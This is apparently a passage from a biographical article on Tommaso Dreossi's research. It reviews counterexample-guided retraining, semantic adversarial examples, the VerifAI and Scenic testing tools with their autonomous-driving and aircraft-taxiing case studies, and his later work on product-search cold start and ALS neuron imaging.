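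The Verified AI agenda already allowed for incomplete methods, because many of the underlying problems are undecidable. In the revised version, Seshia and colleagues doubt that proof at design time will be possible in areas such as autonomous driving. They recommend adding checks at run time and a simpler, verified backup that can take over. One example they cite is a 2017 paper on robot safety by Ankush Desai, Dreossi and Seshia.

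### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can also help repair a network. Engineers often enlarge a training set by adding cropped, flipped or blurred copies of its images, a technique called data augmentation. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) instead added only new images that the network had got wrong.

Their scene generator pastes one to three cars onto a road. It has 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and its 14 dimensions include each car's position and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The generator sets each car's position, so nobody needs to label the images by hand.

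The network was squeezeDet, which draws boxes around the cars it detects. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars it finds. An image counts as a counterexample if either falls below 0.75. After training on 1,500 generated images, squeezeDet scored about 0.98 for both measures on 750 ordinary test images. The group then found 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, adding half to the training set and keeping half for testing. The table gives results on a mixture of the test halves, averaged over five experiments.

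| Change to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random sampling | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| Counterexamples, random with a minimum distance between scenes | 0.767 | 0.882 |
| Counterexamples, Halton sampling | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 0.784 | 0.787 |

Halton sampling gave the best results overall, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of its images. But it took 92 seconds per counterexample, compared with 30 for uniform random sampling.

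The comparison favours their method because the test images came from the same searches as the added training images. The original network also scored low partly because the test contains only images it had failed on. However, the gains did not come with worse results on ordinary images. In a further experiment with 12 retrained networks, recall on the ordinary test set rose for all 12 and precision rose for nine.

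That experiment repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The first round of counterexamples took about 6 hours to generate, the second 14 and the third 26, and the group stopped the fourth after more than 50. They describe this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. The rising times show that this generator was running out of failures it could easily find, but the network may have had other failures that the generator could not produce.

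The group also recorded the properties of each counterexample in an error table to look for patterns. For properties without a natural order, such as the car model, they counted which values occurred together most often. White Porsches, yellow Corvettes and light green Fiats appeared most often in failures. For ordered properties, such as brightness, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data varies most.

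Some of their interpretations are weak. White cars driving away on forest roads occurred 13 times in 500 counterexamples, and they conclude from this that the network does not detect such cars, without reporting how often it succeeded on such scenes. They also contradict themselves on the principal component, first saying that a large value marks a property that makes no difference to the failure and then treating large values as signs of sensitivity.

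The tables were still useful for guiding the search. Sampling based on them found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 287 for Halton sampling and 103 for uniform random sampling. Retraining on 250 of the guided images worked about as well as retraining on 750 random ones. All the images were synthetic, and the group left real road images for later. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes the group's next tool, which includes the method.

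### Errors that matter to the whole system

Much research on the reliability of neural networks concerns adversarial examples, inputs with a small, often imperceptible change that makes a network misclassify them. The usual attack looks for the smallest pixel change that produces a wrong label. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argued that this leaves out the system around the network. A braking system that overlooks a distant car may have time to correct itself, while the same mistake at close range can cause a crash. They wanted researchers to prioritize changes that could plausibly arise in the application and errors that make the whole system violate its requirement. They accepted that arbitrary pixel changes matter when someone is deliberately attacking the system. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines an input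 as adversarial if it leads the system to violate its specification.

Jha, of the University of Wisconsin, Madison, and the two Berkeley authors also tried to use this idea in training, again with the cow detector. One experiment changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, to

$$\max(0,\; k + \hat{y}_{wrong} - \hat{y}_{right}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's confidence in each answer. With $k = -0.1$, a wrong answer costs nothing unless its confidence exceeds that of the right answer by more than 0.1, so training concentrates on confident mistakes. Compared with $k = 0$, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 0.11 to 0.89, but accuracy on the original test set fell from 0.69 to 0.50.

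The authors call this result very preliminary, and it may not be an improvement. A network that gives both answers a confidence of 50% on every picture would have no loss under this formula. It would score about 0.69 on log loss, a standard measure of prediction error. The networks in this experiment scored between 0.68 and 0.70, so they may have learned very little.

In another experiment, they added counterexamples to the training set. The retrained networks reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images, but this measure did not reveal that the car would still hit the cow when it was in an adversarial position. The car hit the cow at a lower speed than before retraining because the system detected it earlier and began to brake sooner.

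Dreossi was also the third of nine authors of a 2018 survey of what one might require of a network. In it, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, catalogue requirements such as fairness and monotonicity. Monotonicity would mean, for example, that a higher income never hurts a loan application if everything else is equal. They also propose a "semantic" form of robustness. If $s$ and $s'$ are descriptions of scenes, $R$ turns a description into a picture and $f$ is the network, then

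$$s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')).$$

In words, similar scenes should get similar answers, however much their pixels differ. A single run cannot violate this requirement, so a tester has to compare pairs of runs. The requirement also doesn't specify which answer is correct, so a network that never detected a car would satisfy it. The region of uncertainty doesn't specify the correct answer either. Seshia and colleagues describe the constraints it places on a network's inputs as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

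## The VerifAI toolkit, and the moves to Amazon and insitro

The Berkeley group's falsifier, picture generator and error tables began as separate pieces of research. In 2019 the group combined them in VerifAI, an open-source Python toolkit for testing systems that contain machine learning. *VERIFAI*, the paper that presents it, has seven authors. The first three, Dreossi, Daniel Fremont and Shromona Ghosh, contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, so Dreossi's first place does not mean he led the work.

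### How the toolkit works

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it can work with many of the simulators companies already use. After connecting a simulator, the user supplies a model of the system (its controllers, its perception code and the physics of the vehicle), a model of the environment, and a requirement. The requirement can be a formula in metric temporal logic (MTL, which is closely related to STL), a numerical objective, or a program that checks each run.

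The toolkit has four modules: the abstract feature space, the samplers that search it, a monitor and the error table. In falsification they work together in a loop:

1. A sampler picks a point in the feature space, for example a particular position and colour for each car.
2. VerifAI sends that point to the simulator, which sets up the scene and runs the complete system.
3. The simulator returns the trajectory, and the monitor computes its robustness or another score.
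4. If the run violates the requirement, VerifAI adds its features to the error table.
5. The sampler picks the next point, and some samplers take the earlier scores into account.

Passive samplers, such as uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, ignore the scores. The paper also lists simulated annealing as passive, although that method normally depends on earlier scores. VerifAI's two active samplers, cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimisation, use the scores to move towards failures.

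Cross-entropy sampling repeatedly shifts its probabilities towards the values that produced the worst runs. For example, if a car's starting distance is between 0 and 100 metres, the sampler might begin with a probability of 0.1 for each ten-metre range. If six of the ten worst runs started between 30 and 40 metres, it raises the probability of that range towards 0.6 and draws again. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score across the whole space, then tries points where the predicted score is bad or very uncertain.

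Active samplers quickly produce many similar counterexamples, while passive ones produce more varied sets, which suit retraining. With random sampling, the share of failing runs also estimates how often the system fails under the chosen conditions. An active sampler searches for failures, so its failure count can't be used for this estimate.

### Describing scenes with Scenic

Users can build a feature space from simple ranges and lists or write it in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language that Fremont, Dreossi and four colleagues published in 2019. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes and how likely each is.

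A short Scenic program in the VerifAI paper describes a crash at an intersection. It puts one car at a random point on the centre line of a lane that goes straight ahead, and another at a random point in the left-turn lane. A third car stands within half a metre of the middle of a lane between them, where it blocks the view. A fourth is 5 to 8 metres behind the third. Each run gives a different version of the same dangerous situation. Users can also add constraints, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks them and draws another.

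### What the case studies found

In the first case study, a self-driving car has to get around a disabled car and traffic cones that block its lane. A conventional program keeps it in its lane while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 metres, the car starts to change lanes. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the disabled car, and the speed and reaction time of the self-driving car.

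The search revealed that the network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The self-driving car then changed lanes too late and crashed into the disabled car. A tester who varied only positions and speeds would have missed this. Dreossi and colleagues write that active samplers found such failures efficiently, but they don't report the number of runs or the failure rate, or compare the samplers with random sampling.

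The second case study reconstructs a March 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving Uber that was going straight through an intersection. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote the Scenic program above to reproduce the accident, and sampled it at random. They wanted to know how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the self-driving car for it to brake in time. They describe how to find this warning time but don't report a value.

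The third case study tests a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. After training it for 100,000 episodes, the group varied the cart's starting position and rotation, and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 settings. It is unclear whether these settings were random, as the caption says, or sampled under the guidance of the reward function, as the text says. If they were random, the controller fails in about 3.8% of the range tested, but if the search was guided, 38 is only the number of failures it found.

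In a final example, the group looked for training settings under which a network learns to drive a weak car up a steep hill. They reversed the sign of the score, so that a "violation" meant a controller that reached the top.

### From simulation to a test track

All these failures happened in simulators and might not happen in reality. A network might fail to detect cones in front of an orange car only because of how the simulator draws them. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures found in simulation also occur with a real car. Dreossi was not an author, but the study relies on VerifAI and Scenic.

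The team built a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, in a driving simulator. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the car could meet the requirement with just over 0.4 metres between its bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

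About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the requirement. The team chose seven tests to repeat on the track. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program, and a dummy stood in for the pedestrian. Two of the seven tests had failed in simulation (F), three were safe but close to failures (M), and two were safe with only safe tests nearby (S).

| Test | Minimum distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Minimum distances on the track |
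|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 m |

Of the eight track runs that the simulations predicted would be unsafe, five were (62.5%), and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 predicted to be safe, 14 were (93.3%). If the simulated results were unrelated to the track results, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding at least five of the six unsafe runs among those eight. However, that calculation treats the runs as independent, and the eight came from only two tests.

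Simulation has a strong practical advantage over track testing. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day to do around 25 runs. At that rate, running all 1,294 tests on the track would have taken about 26 days, and most of the tests would have shown nothing wrong.

But the simulator predicted individual runs poorly. The worst discrepancy was in a run of M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One run of S1, which should have been comfortably safe, came within 0.29 metres of the limit. Some of the difference arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

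To measure the gap between simulation and track, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs and simulated each one five times with the recorded timings. They used the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst-case difference between two paths in space and time. If that difference is small enough, a guarantee proved in simulation carries over to the real car. The difference between track and simulation was 5 to 11 metres or seconds, which the team considers too large for any such guarantee. The simulations also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

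The recordings also suggested why the car had failed. In the collision, Apollo had not detected the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it had wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. The other four unsafe runs looked like planning failures, in which Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. Testing the perception network alone would have missed most of these failures, which supports the Berkeley group's decision to test complete systems.

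### A taxiing aircraft

In a second study from 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used VerifAI to test TaxiNet, diagnose its failures and repair it. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller then steers. Dreossi was again not an author.

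Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team also wanted to test starts up to 8 metres away, so they gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They used the flight simulator X-Plane to vary the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

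Plotting the results against each feature showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the pictures were bright and sharp. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off, the afternoon problem disappeared.

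They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle, much as Dreossi and colleagues had used an always-right classifier in 2017. With those values, the aircraft met the requirement in every failing case they retried, so the fault lay with the network, not the controller.

The team then trained several new versions. The first three below used completely new training sets of the original size. The last three continued training the first of these after adding 20% more images.

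| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original TaxiNet | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus more random images | 85% | – |
| Random set plus images from likely failures | 82% | – |
| Random set plus images of the crossing | 73% | – |

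To find the likely failures, the team extended Scenic so that VerifAI's active samplers could choose some of a scene's features. Until then, a Scenic program had sampled from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results. After around 1,200 runs, cross-entropy sampling had located the crossing without being given its position, putting 79% of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres and 16% on starts between 1,200 and 1,400 metres.

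But adding images from that distribution did not improve the network, and adding only images of the crossing made it clearly worse. Adding more random images worked better than either. This weakens Dreossi and colleagues' 2018 case for retraining on counterexamples. Their test contained only images that the original network had failed on, while this one covered the whole range of conditions. The best version gave extra weight to the difficult parts of the runway, but on the rest it performed worse than the networks trained on the other two new sets. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

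### Ranking products at Amazon

By the time these studies appeared, Dreossi had left for Amazon, where he worked mainly on ranking, language processing and signal analysis for the search engine, according to his insitro profile. He was still at Berkeley for the VerifAI paper in 2019 and was at Amazon Search in Palo Alto by April 2020. That month he was second of five authors on *Treating Cold Start in Product Search by Priors* (Gupta, Dreossi and colleagues, 2020), a two-page conference paper about new products.

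A shop's search engine ranks products partly by how often customers have clicked on or bought them. A new product has no such history, so it ranks low, few customers see it, and it never builds one up. Gupta and colleagues addressed this "cold start" problem by giving each new product an estimated history, called a prior, based on features such as its brand, artist or author. A new album, for example, could start with a click rate that reflects how popular the artist's earlier albums were. Real data replaces the estimate as it comes in.

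They trained a model on about 3 million books, music products and videos to make these estimates. On products it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the real rates of clicks, purchases and consumption (reading, listening or watching). They also report $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain, as 0.88 to 0.90. The two figures for click rate are inconsistent, because they give an $R^2$ of 0.899, and $R^2$ cannot be higher than the square of the correlation on the same data, which is 0.866.

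The stronger evidence is a four-week experiment on 140 million searches, in which some customers got rankings with the priors and others without. With the priors, new products appeared 3.23% more often, clicks on them rose by 1.35%, and consumption rose by 5.42%, all statistically significant differences. The team counted only activity on new products, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers bought more overall or just bought new products in place of old ones.

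Others at Amazon continued the work. Han, Castells and colleagues (2022) reported in *Addressing cold start in product search via empirical Bayes* that new products appeared 13.53% more often in a test on 50 million searches. Two of Dreossi's co-authors contributed to that paper, but he did not.

### Studying ALS at insitro

Dreossi had moved to insitro by 2022. The University of Udine lists him there as an Applied Scientist, while insitro's own profile gives his title as Staff Machine Learning Scientist. Neither page is dated, so it isn't clear when his title changed or whether he still held the post in late 2026. According to insitro's profile, he builds machine-learning systems and analyses data to model neurological diseases.

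His main public work there is a preprint from January 2024, *Deep learning analysis on images of iPSC-derived motor neurons carrying fALS-genetics*. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles, and some families inherit mutations that cause it. The team studied eight such mutations by growing matched pairs of motor neurons from stem cells, with and without a mutation, and looking for differences in microscope images. The first eight authors, including Dreossi, are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

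Much of the analysis concerns TDP-43, a protein that normally sits in the cell's nucleus. In about 97% of ALS patients, it leaves the nucleus and forms clumps elsewhere in the cell. insitro's code repository for the paper lists the main analyses. One uses a numerical summary of each cell's shape to predict how far TDP-43 has moved, then compares the prediction with the measured value. Another uses these summaries to estimate which genes are more or less active in the mutant cells. A third trains classifiers to tell mutant cells from healthy ones.

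The team had to rule out simpler explanations for the differences. How far TDP-43 moves correlates with cell density, so a mutation that changed only density could appear to have a disease effect. They adjusted for density and compared samples of similar density. A classifier might also learn to recognise the donor instead of the mutation, so they tested it on cells from donors excluded from the training data.

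In a later article, *Rewriting the playbook for ALS drug development*, insitro writes that neurons with mutations in three different genes showed similar changes in shape, and that these changes tracked the problems with TDP-43. The company used such patterns to look for drug targets with Bristol Myers Squibb, its partner on ALS since 2020. Eaton (2026) reported in *BMS, insitro add two more targets to AI-powered ALS partnership* that Bristol Myers Squibb added a second and a third target to the programme in March 2026, which earned insitro $10 million. According to insitro, acting on the targets made damaged neurons grow again in the laboratory. This does not yet show that a drug would help patients, and insitro's article does not mention Dreossi.

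### Statements on AI safety

There is no known interview, talk or essay by Dreossi on AI safety, so the only evidence of his views is his papers, most of which he wrote with others. In the VerifAI paper, he and his co-authors see a "pressing need for formal methods and tools" as machine learning spreads into safety-critical systems.
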